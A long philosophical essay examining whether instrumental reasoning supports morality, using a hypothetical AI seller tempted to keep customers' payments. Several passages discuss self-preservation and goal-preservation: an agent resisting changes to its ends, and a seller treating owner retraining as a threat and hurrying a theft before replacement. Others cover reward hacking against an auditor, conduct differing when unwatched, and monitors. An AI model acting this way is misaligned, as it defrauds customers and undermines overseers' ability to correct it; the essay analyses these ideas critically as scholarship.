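Arvan calls the rule expressing the fourth step the Categorical-Instrumental Imperative. It is instrumental because following it is meant to serve the agent's interests, and categorical because the agreement has to hold whatever those interests turn out to be. Arvan therefore adds to instrumental rationality a strong desire to know one's future interests and a particular way of satisfying that desire.

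Dees first objects to Arvan's mathematics. Arvan argues that betting on one's future is pointless because there are infinitely many possible good outcomes and infinitely many bad ones, so the expected utility of any bet is infinity minus infinity, which he takes to be zero. But infinity minus infinity has no definite value. Since the probabilities of all one's possible lives add up to 1, the expected utility also can't exceed the utility of the best life, which is surely finite.

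Ordinary calculation can in fact handle possible regret. Suppose the seller gains 5 from a theft if it never regrets it, but will value the theft at −10 if it does. If the probability of regret is p, the theft has an expected utility of

5(1 − p) − 10p = 5 − 15p

Honest delivery is worth 3, so the seller should ship if p, the chance of regretting the theft, is greater than 2/15, or about 13 per cent. If that chance is only 10 per cent, the theft is worth 3.5 and the seller should steal. A larger penalty can represent a stronger aversion to regret, so this doesn't require a new theory of rationality.

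Dees's more important objection is that Arvan relies on controversial claims about how we should reason about our present and possible future selves. These claims go well beyond the means-end rationality that everyone accepts, so Arvan fails his own requirement. Arvan also assumes that we must care about our future selves, an assumption Parfit gave us reason to question.

It is hard to see why an agent should aim for agreement with *every* possible self. One possible future self regrets the theft and another regrets having missed the chance to steal, so no choice will please both. The agent could weight each self by its probability, but then it is calculating expected utilities again. It could instead look for a compromise that is fair to all of them, but a purely self-interested agent has no evident reason to be fair to selves that will probably never exist.

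Dees raises a similar problem about other people. The mere possibility that I will come to care about strangers doesn't give me an instrumental reason to count their interests equally with mine now. Whatever my future holds, I will still be one of the parties to the agreement, so I don't need to ignore the interests I know I have. Dees concludes that Arvan brings in an idea of fairness that instrumental reasoning doesn't supply. The same problem arises with negotiation, because Arvan wants the parties to have roughly equal bargaining power, and we need moral standards to decide what kind of equality matters.

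Arvan later defended the approach through a theory of prudence, in *Neurofunctional Prudence and Morality* (2020). He argues that because life is so uncertain, prudent people learn to avoid wrongdoing as a matter of course. They can't reliably tell which wrongs will lead to punishment, guilt or the loss of friends, and a mistake may ruin their lives. This argument is more plausible than one that adds infinities, and it may explain why many sensible people don't calculate whether to steal. But it shows only that a firm aversion to wrongdoing is usually a good policy for creatures like us. It also starts from concern for one's life as a whole, so it assumes more than instrumental rationality.

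An artificial agent might not have Arvan's problem. Suppose the seller's final end is to maximize its balance, and it knows that this end will never change. It can then predict its future interests perfectly, because they are the same as its present ones. It might regret a theft that lost money, but it will never feel remorse. The chance of moral regret is therefore zero, and the theft is worth the full 5.

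Many real systems have less stable goals because their owners can retrain them. A seller that expects its owner to make it more honest next month is somewhat unsure what it will want, but it has reason to take its later version's values into account only if it already cares about satisfying them. Otherwise it may treat retraining as a threat to its current goals and try to finish the theft before the new version replaces it.

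### Whether an agent can decline to be one

Korsgaard, Gewirth, and Hooker and Kim all look for moral requirements in the nature of agency, an approach philosophers call constitutivism. The rules of chess determine what counts as playing chess, so someone who moves her king three squares isn't playing chess at all. If certain norms similarly determine what counts as acting, then anyone who acts seems to be committed to them.

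Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, grants for the sake of argument that agency has such norms, and asks why anyone should care. He imagines a "shmagent", a being that is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim agents must have. When it is told that its behaviour doesn't count as action, the shmagent replies that it is happy with what it does instead. A person who wants to move her king three squares can stop playing chess and play some other game. To show that she should follow the rules, we need a reason for her to play chess. Enoch thinks that we likewise need a reason to be agents to show that we should follow the norms of agency.

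Constitutivists often reply that nobody can opt out of agency. The shmagent asks for a reason to be an agent, but asking for reasons and acting on the answers is part of what agents do. Deciding to give up agency would itself be an action, whereas someone can quit chess without making a chess move.

Enoch doubts that being unable to stop being an agent gives the rules of agency any authority. If you could never leave a chess game, you might still see no reason to try to win. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) holds that the objection is much weaker than people suppose, because both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norm comes from. According to *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, the nature of agency could give agents genuine reasons even if they had no reason to be agents. Parents, for example, have reasons to feed their children even if they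 had no reason to become parents. This is a fair point about the structure of Enoch's argument, but parents' reasons seem to come from their children's needs, not from the definition of a parent.

Constitutivists face a dilemma when they try to draw moral conclusions from agency. They may define agency thinly, as having ends and choosing means to them. Agency in this sense is plausibly inescapable, since even a thieving seller that picks an untraceable account can't easily deny that it is an agent, but nothing follows about the buyer's rights. If they instead define agency richly, so that an agent must regard its principles as laws for everyone, moral requirements may follow. But the seller can then admit that it isn't an agent of this kind and still write to customers, compare couriers and hide the money.

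The dilemma is especially awkward in the case of machines, because an engineer could build a trading program that plans and negotiates without ever checking whether its principles could be laws for everyone. Calling the program a shmagent rather than an agent would not make it less dangerous. People, by contrast, may find it hard to imagine themselves without the capacities that Korsgaard describes, and may reasonably regard the shmagent as a philosopher's fiction.

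### Williams and Street on coherent wrongdoers

Bernard Williams argued that an agent has a reason to do something only if the reason connects with what he called its subjective motivational set, which includes its desires, loyalties and projects. An agent can be wrong about what reasons it has. In Williams's example, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle contains gin, but it contains petrol. He thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he doesn't. An agent can also discover new reasons by deliberating, for instance when it realizes that something it already cares about requires it to keep its word.

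Williams thinks an agent has no reason to keep its word if nothing in its motivational set would lead it to do so, however well it deliberated. He considers a man who treats his wife badly and isn't moved by anything we say to him. We can call the man selfish or brutal and wish he were different, but Williams denies that we add anything true by insisting that he has a reason to treat her better.

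According to Kong, Korsgaard accepts that reasons must be able to motivate the agent and claims that moral reasons do, because they come from the structure of every rational will. Williams's requirement therefore doesn't refute her by itself. To meet it, though, she has to identify something in the seller's own point of view that could motivate it to ship, and her argument from the means-end requirement doesn't seem to provide this.

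Sharon Street reaches a conclusion similar to Williams's from a position closer to Korsgaard's. She agrees with Korsgaard that reasons depend on the standpoint of agents who value things, and that valuing has formal requirements. Someone who claims to value an end but is completely and knowingly indifferent to the necessary means doesn't really value it. But she denies that these requirements tell us what to value. She imagines a perfectly coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula who values torturing people above everything else. In her view, he has no reason to stop unless something else he values gives him one.

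Critics of Street have argued that this position is unstable. They say that if she denies that the means-end requirement has any authority, she undermines her own account of reasons, which depends on it, and that if she accepts its authority for every agent, she has no good ground for rejecting Kant's further requirements. She can reply that following the means-end requirement is part of valuing something, whereas a person can clearly value his own success without valuing anyone else's. Nobody has shown that a cruel person like Caligula must misunderstand his own values.

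Williams and Street would deny that the seller makes any mistake in reasoning when it robs the buyer that is closing down, provided the seller knows the facts, wants only the money and has coherent ends. But they don't have to approve of the theft. The buyer's values give it excellent reasons to condemn the theft and demand its money back, and other people may have good reasons to help the buyer.

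## Whether an artificial agent can choose its own ends and laws

If Williams and Street are right, a seller that wants only money can rob the buyer without making any mistake in reasoning. But the seller might stop wanting only money. People sometimes give up an ambition that has directed their whole lives, and perhaps a sufficiently intelligent machine would do the same. Many writers on the long-term risks of AI think a rational machine would not.

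### Why a rational agent would keep its ends

Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. He holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final end, so a machine far more intelligent than any human might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. By intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which is roughly instrumental rationality. He allows some exceptions, such as a very simple system that may lack the memory for complicated ends, or an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which agents are possible, and it doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a machine any end they liked.

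The orthogonality thesis fits Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act, but Bostrom doesn't think it depends on that view. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, an intelligent agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might never acquire those beliefs. Bostrom borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but the man could still be a brilliant planner, which is all Bostrom's argument requires. Someone who thinks the sand-counter's goal is irrational can still accept the thesis, because Bostrom's definition of intelligence doesn't cover whether an agent's goals are rational.

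The thesis leaves open whether an agent could start with one end and later choose another. Bostrom argues that it would usually have reason not to, and credits the underlying idea to Stephen Omohundro, who proposed in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to have certain "basic drives" unless someone counteracted them. The argument for preserving one's ends is short:

1. A rational agent judges its options by the final ends it has now.
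2. It is more likely to achieve those ends if it still has them later.
3. Changing them would therefore usually make it less likely to achieve them.
4. So a rational agent has reason to keep its final ends, and to stop others from changing them.

Suppose the seller's final end is to have as much money as possible, and it expects to earn 3 a week for the next ten weeks. If it stopped caring about money and gave its goods away, it would earn nothing. It wouldn't miss the 30 afterwards, but it has to decide while money is still its final end, and by that standard the change is a loss of 30.

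The argument covers only final ends. An agent will change its subordinate ends whenever it learns of a better way to achieve its final ones. Bostrom also describes cases in which an agent would change a final end on purpose. It might adopt the end of honouring its commitments so that partners could trust it, much as MacIntosh recommended, or change its ends because it already wants to become a compassionate agent. It might also discard a part of its utility function if storing it would take more resources than that part is ever likely to be worth. In all these cases the agent's existing ends justify the change.

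Philosophers who have examined the argument more formally disagree about it. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask which choices instrumental rationality favours when an agent's desires are picked at random, and finds a bias towards preserving those desires. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues in reply to Bostrom that such arguments need an account of what it is to *promote* an end, and that the accounts philosophers have offered, such as making the end more probable, don't support them.

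### Ends that change with understanding

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) thinks the argument for goal preservation wrongly separates what an agent wants from what it believes about the world. He asks whether a machine could choose its own goal, not just work without human guidance, and offers two reasons to think that a machine with a general understanding of the world could.

A machine that learns will have to decide what its goal means, and its makers can't foresee what it will decide. Suppose its goal is to make as many paper clips as possible, and it is about to turn all the paper, and all the people who might use paper, into paper clips. It then has to decide whether an object that nobody can ever use to clip paper is still a paper clip. Defining a paper clip by its alloy and shape wouldn't remove the difficulty, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that may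 turn out to be wrong. If someone from the eighteenth century had told us to collect phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off, we would have to decide whether to follow the words as their author understood them or as he would have understood them if he had known more chemistry.

Bostrom could accept nearly all of this. He mentions that an agent that adopts a new way of describing the world might have to translate its goal into the new description. A seller that discovers that its balance is only an entry in a database still wants money, and it will look for whatever in its new picture of the world best matches what it wanted before. So the content of an end can shift as an agent learns, sometimes enough to surprise the designer, but nothing makes the shift more likely to help than to harm the buyer.

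Totschnig's other reason concerns whether the agent regards its goal as *valid*:

1. A general intelligence understands the world, including its own construction and history.
2. It therefore understands that a goal has authority only if some value or principle supports it.
3. It won't pursue a goal that it regards as having no such support.
4. It will therefore adopt whatever goals its own values support, and may drop the one it was given.

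He considers four views about where values come from: the objective world, the agent's own reason, its evolution, or its own will. Under each view, he expects a general AI to change its original goal once it finds values in that source. He concludes that we needn't fear a machine that turns everything into paper clips, but also can't hope for a superhuman machine that stays under our control.

The third premise is the weak one. Someone who learns that she likes sugar because sugar helped her ancestors survive doesn't lose her taste for it. Likewise, the seller could understand that its owner gave it the desire for money for no deep reason, agree that no higher value supports the desire, and still want money. Totschnig's machine would be troubled by a goal without support only if it already cared about having goals it could justify. Perhaps any mind with a general understanding of the world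 would care about this, but Totschnig and Bostrom disagree on exactly this point, and Totschnig can't derive it from understanding alone.

If we grant Totschnig's premises, machines can change their ends for reasons. Whether the new ends would be moral depends on which view of values is true. On a Kantian view, reason would lead the seller to the moral law. If its values come from its own will, it might choose making money as its end again. Totschnig is therefore too confident in dismissing the fear of the paper-clip machine, since an agent that gave up making paper clips could adopt an equally dangerous goal.

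The computer scientist Louise Dennis replied to him in the same journal. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis 2020) agrees that a machine may change its goal, but for more practical reasons. An agent can avoid changing its goal only if it can foresee which acts would change it, and a perfect model of the world would have to be as complex as the world. The seller might install an update that it expects to make it faster, and the update might change its goal. Machines with limited time may also pick an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best, or prefer a safe option to a risky one with a higher expected utility. Such a machine might even knowingly change its goal.

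This is a good objection to the claim that a rational machine would never change its ends. However, it mostly shows that ends can change by accident or through shortcuts. A change caused by a bad software update is not an exercise of reason, any more than one caused by a blow to the head.

Dennis also questions whether an agent must be able to change its ultimate goal to be fully autonomous. She imagines a machine with the fixed goal of serving humanity that makes paper clips until there are enough, then turns to something more useful. It would keep adopting and dropping goals, and most people would probably call it autonomous. She also notes that some of the values Totschnig expects a machine to discover could never change once it had them. She suggests that if an autonomous agent can have unchangeable values, its designers might be able to supply them, making the machine both autonomous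 and friendly.

### Whether general intelligence includes reflection on ends

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for one kind of intelligence. They deny that one can use it to argue that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's survival:

1. The claim that such an AI would escape human control assumes *general* intelligence, like that of human beings but greater.
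2. General intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them.
3. The orthogonality thesis holds only for *instrumental* intelligence, which takes its goals as given.
4. The two claims are therefore about different kinds of intelligence, and nobody can combine them to show that AI threatens our survival.

Müller and Cannon ask how a program whose goal is to win at chess could become dangerous. It would have to look beyond the board and realize that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that more electricity would help it calculate. They imagine a greatly improved Go program that can think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning" but can't think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They find the line between these thoughts arbitrary. They argue that a program that can widen its view enough to threaten us should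 also be able to question its goal.

They illustrate general intelligence with an army general, who has to decide which battles matter, while a foot soldier only has to follow orders. But the example supports their opponents, because the general gives up a battle in order to win the war. She revises a lesser goal to serve a higher one, as Bostrom would expect, and nothing in the example gives her a reason to reconsider the goal of winning the war.

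Bostrom's defenders can also accept that the Go program is able to think about ethics. It might know that its plan would cause suffering, and that people consider bribing an opponent dishonourable. It could ask itself whether anything is more important than winning, and answer, by the only standard it has, that nothing is. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence doesn't determine the answer to this question, which is compatible with a clever agent being able to ask it.

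Müller and Cannon anticipate that defenders of the thesis could say either that no goal is better than any other or that a machine might see what is right without being moved to do it. They reply, reasonably, that each is a controversial claim about ethics that needs its own defence. They could add that if superintelligence means surpassing human beings at every kind of thinking, it should include moral thinking. But a machine that lacked only moral insight could still outwit us in business and war, and Müller and Cannon concede that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage.

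Their best evidence comes from human beings. They say that someone brought up to care only about counting sand or making paper clips could reflect on this goal and revise it. That seems right, but such a person would also get hungry, bored and lonely, and she would have friends who thought she was wasting her life. She could use any of these concerns to question her goal, while a machine that cared about nothing else would have no other concerns to use.

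The human case therefore shows that ends can change, and that they can change for reasons when an agent's ends conflict. It doesn't show that they change for the better. Müller and Cannon remark that a superintelligent being might conclude that human extinction was the ethically best outcome, though they don't advocate this view.

### Whether dropping an end is a mistake

A more recent challenge starts from instrumental rationality itself. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. Bostrom's argument relies only on means-rationality. They argue that means-rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its ends:

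1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the ends it has.
2. As long as the agent still has an end, it hasn't yet failed to achieve it by abandoning it.
3. Once it has abandoned the end, it is no longer required to take the means to it.
4. There is therefore no time at which abandoning an end makes the agent fail to take a required means to an end it has.

Suppose that on Monday the seller intends to ship a parcel on Friday. It knows that an update that night will erase this intention unless it presses "save". It doesn't press "save", and on Friday it doesn't ship the parcel, because it no longer intends to. According to the timing argument, the seller has done nothing irrational on either day.

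But the seller seems to have made its mistake on Monday. It intended to ship the parcel, believed it would do so only if it already intended to press the button, and didn't intend to press it. The means-end requirement rules out this combination. The seller can be at fault before it fails at anything, just as a traveller who intends to catch an early train and knowingly doesn't set her alarm is already incoherent that evening, even if the railway later cancels the train. Southan and colleagues answer that the seller's case is different because the missing means is the end itself, and that means-rationality doesn't forbid an agent to set itself up to fail at an end it will no longer have when it fails. This answer is unconvincing because on Monday the seller still intends the parcel to go out on Friday.

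The paper is more convincing about a seller that instead gives up the intention on Monday. On the wide-scope reading, an agent may satisfy the requirement by dropping the end, so changing its mind is not in itself incoherent, and this seller has violated nothing.

Maximizing expected utility is more demanding. The seller that expects to earn 30 over ten weeks scores all ten by its current utility function, so it rates abandoning its interest in money as worse than keeping it. It could avoid this result by scoring each week by the utility function it will have that week. But then its best plan would be to stop trading and adopt an end that it can't fail to achieve, such as the sun rising. Bostrom's conclusion therefore holds for the kind of agent he has in mind, which evaluates the whole future by its present ends.

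If the timing argument succeeds, it shows that an agent may change its ends without being irrational. It doesn't give a reason for the change, and it applies equally to a greedy seller that gives up money as an end and to an honest seller that gives up honesty.

### Whether a machine's law is always its designer's

Suppose a machine does change its ends and adopts a rule against stealing. One might object that the rule isn't really its own, because people built the process that led to it. Kant considered a similar worry about human beings in the *Critique of Practical Reason*. If God were the cause of our actions, he wrote, each of us would be an automaton like those built by the eighteenth-century inventor Jacques de Vaucanson, one of which played the flute. Even if the automaton could think, and the immediate causes of its movements lay inside it, someone else would be their ultimate cause,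 so its freedom would be an illusion.

Fedotova (2023), in *The Problem of the Possibility of an Artificial Moral Agent*, applies this to AI:

1. An agent acts morally only if its will gives itself the law and doesn't depend on outside influences.
2. People determine what an AI does, for purposes of their own.
3. An AI is therefore heteronomous.
4. An AI therefore can't act morally.

She adds that a program's unexpected behaviour isn't a sign that it has a will, because its developers will treat the behaviour as an error and correct it. In her view, a machine also lacks any sense of duty and the understanding that lets people recognize a situation as a moral one. She recommends that designers make AI comply with laws that protect human freedom and rights, rather than try to give it moral principles.

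Ryan Tonkens raised a related problem in *A Challenge for Machine Ethics* (2009). He argued that an ethical theory is suitable for a machine only if the theory permits people to build that machine, and he doubted that Kant's ethics meets this condition. Kant forbids treating rational beings merely as means, which engineers seem to do if they make a rational agent in order to use it and settle its law in advance. A consistent Kantian machine might then conclude that nobody should have made it. The engineers could reply that their machine isn't a rational agent and so can't be wronged, but then they have built a device that produces Kantian verdicts, not a Kantian agent. Sanwoolu, who wants machines only to be morally constrained, could accept this, but anyone who hopes for more than constraint could not.

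Both objections depend on how we think about human upbringing. A merchant's daughter learns from her parents not to keep other people's deposits. At six she obeys because they tell her to. By thirty she has thought about what deposits are for, has seen what happens to people who lose them, and would go on returning them even if her parents changed their minds. The rule and its source are the same, but she now accepts it for reasons of her own. If a rule were heteronomous whenever somebody else had instilled it, nearly everyone's rules would be heteronomous, including hers.

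Kant exempts human beings by holding that we belong to the natural world, where earlier causes determine everything we do, but can also regard ourselves as members of an order outside it, in which we are free. In his view, God creates us as members of that order without causing our actions. Fedotova relies on this difference when she places machines entirely within nature. But Kant also holds that we can never observe this freedom, so inspecting a person and a machine could not establish that only the person has it. Without Kant's metaphysics, anyone making the objection has to point to something the daughter can do with her rule that the machine can't.

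A more useful test is whether an agent can examine a rule, endorse it for reasons, and reject it if the reasons fail. Suppose the seller's instructions include "Ship whatever has been paid for" and, because of a typing error, "Never ship to a customer whose name has seven letters". A seller that follows both rules just because they are on the list treats them as orders. Another seller might explain what the shipping rule protects, and keep shipping paid orders even if its owner deleted that rule. It might also find nothing that the name rule protects and ask its owner to delete it. This seller has adopted only the shipping rule as its own, although its owner wrote both.

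Designers could cheat on this test by training the seller to approve of whatever they wrote. People can treat a child similarly, for example by raising her in a sect that punishes doubt. Endorsement is therefore worth little unless some fact or argument could have led the agent to withhold it. A weaker objection is that the agent's standards for examining rules also came from its designers. The merchant's daughter also got her standards from her upbringing and her language, and she can examine each of her convictions only in the light of the others.

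Fedotova's remark about errors identifies a more important difference. Parents gradually lose control over their children, but the seller's owner can restore yesterday's version of the seller whenever it rejects a rule the owner wants it to keep. The seller may be able to examine its rules, but it can't live by its conclusions. This limit depends on what the owner allows, however, and an owner could allow more. Tonkens's challenge also depends on what the owner allows. People sometimes have children because they need help on the farm, and we think they treat the children *merely* as means only if they never let them become anything but farmhands.

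Endorsing a law also doesn't make it moral. Endorsement guarantees only one of the four marks of a self-imposed moral law, which is that the agent gives the law to itself. For example, a thief raised by thieves could examine stealing carefully, find that it is profitable, and endorse it.

### Designing agents that can judge their ends

Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, want designers to build machines that reason about which ends are good as well as how to achieve them. They start from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's criticism of what he calls the standard model, in which people specify an objective and the machine optimizes it. The danger is that the machine will give us exactly what we asked for rather than what we want, as the gods did for King Midas. Russell proposes instead that machines pursue *our* objectives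 while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. This uncertainty gives a machine a reason to consult us and to let us switch it off.

Wright and Sparks consider this an improvement, but they object that what people want is sometimes bad. If the owner wants to cheat the small shop that pays by standing order, a seller that has perfectly learned the owner's wishes will help to cheat it. They would prefer a seller that could recognize there is no good reason to pursue this end. They also say that the uncertainty in Russell's design is ad hoc, while their approach explains why a machine should be uncertain, because any agent trying to find out which ends are worth pursuing has reason to doubt whether it has found them. They don't claim that such a machine would be autonomous in Kant's sense, and think machines may never have the freedom this requires.

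This aim is attractive, but designers must still work out how to teach a machine what a good reason is. If they train it on their own verdicts, it may learn only to predict their moral opinions, much as Russell's machine learns to predict our wishes.

*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) uses the political philosopher John Rawls's standard, by which a person in the political sense has two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand and apply fair terms of cooperation and to act *from* them, not merely in accordance with them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of one's own good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI could in principle have both powers even if it never felt anything. They don't think today's systems have them or that future systems will develop them spontaneously, so designers would have to deliberately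 try to build them. Training could serve the role that moral education serves for citizens. The system would also have to persist over time, because Rawls attributes these powers to someone who exercises them over a whole life.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar interpret acting from a principle by its role in Rawls's theory, where it distinguishes committed citizens from those who cooperate only while it suits them. On this interpretation, a machine acts from justice if its commitment would hold across the whole range of circumstances, including those in which it would gain by defecting. Researchers could test for this by simulating a vote and putting the machine sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority. They could also intervene on the machine's internal representations, which nobody can do with a citizen's, to find out whether the principle is really producing the decision.

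The behavioural half of this standard is too easy to meet. A seller with a large enough penalty for breaking promises would be just as reliable. Among other mechanisms, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar mention a separate monitor that intercepts forbidden actions. With a good enough monitor, the whole system would deliver every parcel even if the agent inside it planned to steal each payment. Evidence about the agent's internal reasoning is more relevant, since it could show whether the agent ships because of the principle or because of the monitor.

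Their account of revising one's good is similarly undemanding. They suggest that a machine could do this by writing and amending a stable description of its values, goals and attachments. An AI seller might amend its description because it had found a better reason or because a customer had tricked it, but it would be judging its ends only in the first case. Rawls, however, deliberately set a low standard so that citizens who disagree about free will and the soul could all accept it. A machine could meet that standard while Kantians still disputed whether the law it followed was its own.

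### An agent that chooses badly

A machine that can reject a bad rule may also reject a good one. Totschnig himself asks how confident we can be that the law a machine gives itself will include respect for human beings. Kant would say that an autonomous will can't choose a bad law, since for him a free will and a will under the moral law are the same thing. But neither this view nor Hooker and Kim's definition of autonomy stops an engineer from building an agent that replaces its own principles and ends up like Street's Caligula. A person who reasons her way to a monstrous principle is also only one person, whereas a thousand copies of the seller might all reach the same principle at about the same time.

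Designers might let an agent revise some of its commitments but not others. Dennis describes several systems in which ethical rules limit the pursuit of goals, including a proposed "ethical governor" that can veto an autonomous weapon's choice of target if it would violate the laws of war. Rawls's citizens are similarly free to change their religion, career or idea of a good life as often as they like, provided that they remain willing to cooperate on fair terms. A trading agent could choose its markets and long-term projects while a fixed rule stopped it from keeping payment for goods it hadn't shipped.

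The drawback is that the agent can't reject the moral rule, which we wanted it to adopt as its own. It might still endorse the restriction. Someone who expects to drink at a party can give a friend her car keys beforehand and be glad she did, even while she is demanding them back. A seller that knew its training might have left it with bad values could likewise want its owner to be able to overrule it. But it would have to doubt its own judgment to want this, and a seller that was mistaken about its values might be sure of them.

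## Whether present AI systems follow rules as means or for their own sake

Companies train AI agents to follow moral rules, and many of these agents follow them most of the time. A trading agent trained this way might ship every paid order because it expects to gain by shipping, because it values keeping its word, or because it has learned from human writing that honest merchants ship what they sell.

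### How rules enter a model

A developer can reward outcomes. Suppose the seller's owner trains it by reinforcement learning and scores it on profit, minus a fine for every theft an auditor finds. The seller will probably learn to ship whenever theft would cost more than it brings in. If the auditor misses thefts from customers who never complain, the training rewards those thefts, and the seller may learn to steal from those customers and be honest with everyone else.

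A developer can also reward the seller for following the rule, whatever the outcome. The seller's score then falls whenever it keeps a payment without shipping. This rewards honesty even when it is unprofitable, but only where the scorer can recognize dishonesty.

In constitutional AI, the developer instead writes a set of principles, called a constitution, and uses it to produce training examples. *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026) illustrates this with a user who asks how to steal his grandfather's wallet. A model trained only to be helpful explains how. A model with the constitution in its instructions then criticizes this answer and rewrites it as a refusal. Finally, the developer trains the target model on the question and the refusal.

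In its 2026 constitution, which Del Pinal and colleagues quote, Anthropic says it wants its model Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent" with "skill, judgment, nuance, and sensitivity". Anthropic seems to want more than obedience, since a model that only obeyed rules would have little use for judgment. But training may not produce the model a developer hopes for.

The choice of training method does not settle whether an AI system follows rules as means or for their own sake. Rewards change a network's weights during training, and those weights still determine its behavior after the rewards stop. Rewarding an AI seller for shipping goods might lead it to value delivery, or to value high scores and ship whenever it thinks somebody may be scoring it. Training it on answers rewritten to fit a set of principles might lead it to care about what the principles protect, or only to write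 what an honest merchant would write. Parents who praise a child for telling the truth face a similar uncertainty, because she may come to value honesty or only the praise.

### What would tell the motives apart

A delivery log can't show whether a seller holds itself to a law or has a large enough penalty for theft. But an experimenter can often find out whether a seller follows a rule as a means to something else.

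Offering an agent more money to be dishonest tests how much weight it gives to honesty, but doesn't show why it is honest. A seller that cares only about money and has a discount factor of 0.9 resists any theft that brings up to 18 more than shipping, because losing a regular buyer for good would cost it 18. Another seller ignores future orders but values keeping its word at 18. It resists exactly the same thefts, and both sellers steal if the prize is 500, since even an agent that values honesty for its own sake may give it up for enough money.

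The two sellers behave differently once the experimenter removes what the prudent seller hopes to gain by being honest. The table shows the largest extra gain from a single theft that each seller would turn down.

| Situation | Prudent seller | Seller that values its word |
|---|---|---|
| A regular buyer notices every theft | 18 | 18 |
| A regular buyer notices one theft in twenty | 0.9 | 18 |
| The buyer is closing down after this order | 0 | 18 |

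An ordinary theft brings 2 more than shipping, so the prudent seller robs both the inattentive buyer and the buyer that is closing down. If a seller stops being honest when the experimenter removes the benefits of honesty, that is good evidence that its honesty was a means to those benefits. If it stays honest, she has ruled out only those benefits as its motive, and it may still hope to please its owner, for example.

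The seller may also doubt her message that nobody is watching, and reasonably so if the model has read about safety tests. She might do better to let the seller discover for itself that the logging system has failed, though a suspicious seller could take that as a test too. Finding a difference between watched and unwatched conduct is therefore much stronger evidence than finding none.

A seller's behavior in the last round is hard to interpret. If it keeps the payment without shipping, it may have calculated its gain or may be repeating game theory it memorized. If it ships the order, it may value keeping its word or may simply have the habit of shipping.

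To detect imitation, the experimenter needs a case that the seller's training never covered, such as a buyer paying twice by mistake. A seller that cares about not taking other people's money returns the second payment, while one that has only learned to write "shipped" after "paid" may send a second parcel. The experimenter could also swap the labels of the options, so that "ship" now means keeping the money, and see whether the seller follows the meaning or the word. But a clever seller that would steal when it was profitable could also pass both tests. Passing them would show that the seller understands the rule, which it needs to do whether it keeps the rule as a means or as an end.

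### Moral rewards in social dilemmas

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, rewarded a model directly for moral conduct. They trained versions of Gemma2-2b-it, a small open language model, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with different rewards. One version's reward was its own points in the game. A utilitarian version's reward was the two players' combined points. A deontological version, named after the ethics of duty, received a penalty of 3 whenever it defected against a partner that had cooperated. A mixed version received both its own points and this penalty.

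With the trading payoffs, the mixed reward would favour shipping, but it would favour theft again if the prize rose above 6. The deontological reward doesn't include money, so no prize would change which act it favoured. A developer who wants an agent to follow a rule even when breaking it would earn more has a reason to keep the payoffs out of the reward.

The deontological norm carried over to four games that the model hadn't trained on. This is encouraging, because the model had evidently learned more than a fixed response to one table of payoffs. But the norm, "don't defect against a partner that cooperated", depends only on the players' moves, so an agent can apply it in any new game that has a cooperative move without working out what anybody will gain or lose.

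The utilitarian version had a harder task, and its training carried over less well. It was trained on the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent that simply learns to cooperate will earn a high combined payoff, so the training couldn't distinguish concern for that payoff from a habit of cooperating. In the new game, the model kept to the habit, even where cooperating lowered the players' combined payoff. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two action labels, the trained models' behaviour changed, which suggests that they had partly learned to prefer a label.

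These models were small, and a larger one might learn the intended end more accurately. Still, the result is a reason not to infer an agent's ends from its reward. In her 2026 talk *Between Rules and Reasoning*, Tennant asked whether we are "teaching AI to mimic behavior without understanding the stakes". She proposes combining formal rules with reinforcement learning so that agents internalize moral goals, but the utilitarian version shows how difficult it is to tell whether they have.

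The moral conduct of models without this special training also varies with their circumstances. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) put models into prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games and varied whether their survival was at risk, who their opponent was, and whether the choice concerned privacy, green production, honest reporting under a contract or no moral issue. All three factors affected how morally the models acted. An agent that breaks a rule to survive may still value the rule for its own sake, but value survival more. The effect of the moral framing is harder to explain this way, unless the agent thinks, for example, that privacy matters more than keeping a contract. The agent may just be responding to the wording of the scenario.

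### Models trained on an ethical character

Training on written principles seems to affect much more than the cases in the training examples. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a version of the open model Mistral-7B trained only to be helpful. They wrote four constitutions. The consequentialist one required the model to judge acts by their results, and the deontological one, based on Kant, required it to follow rules that everyone could consistently adopt. The virtue constitution drew on Aristotle, and the subordinate one required the model to accept human goals and authority.

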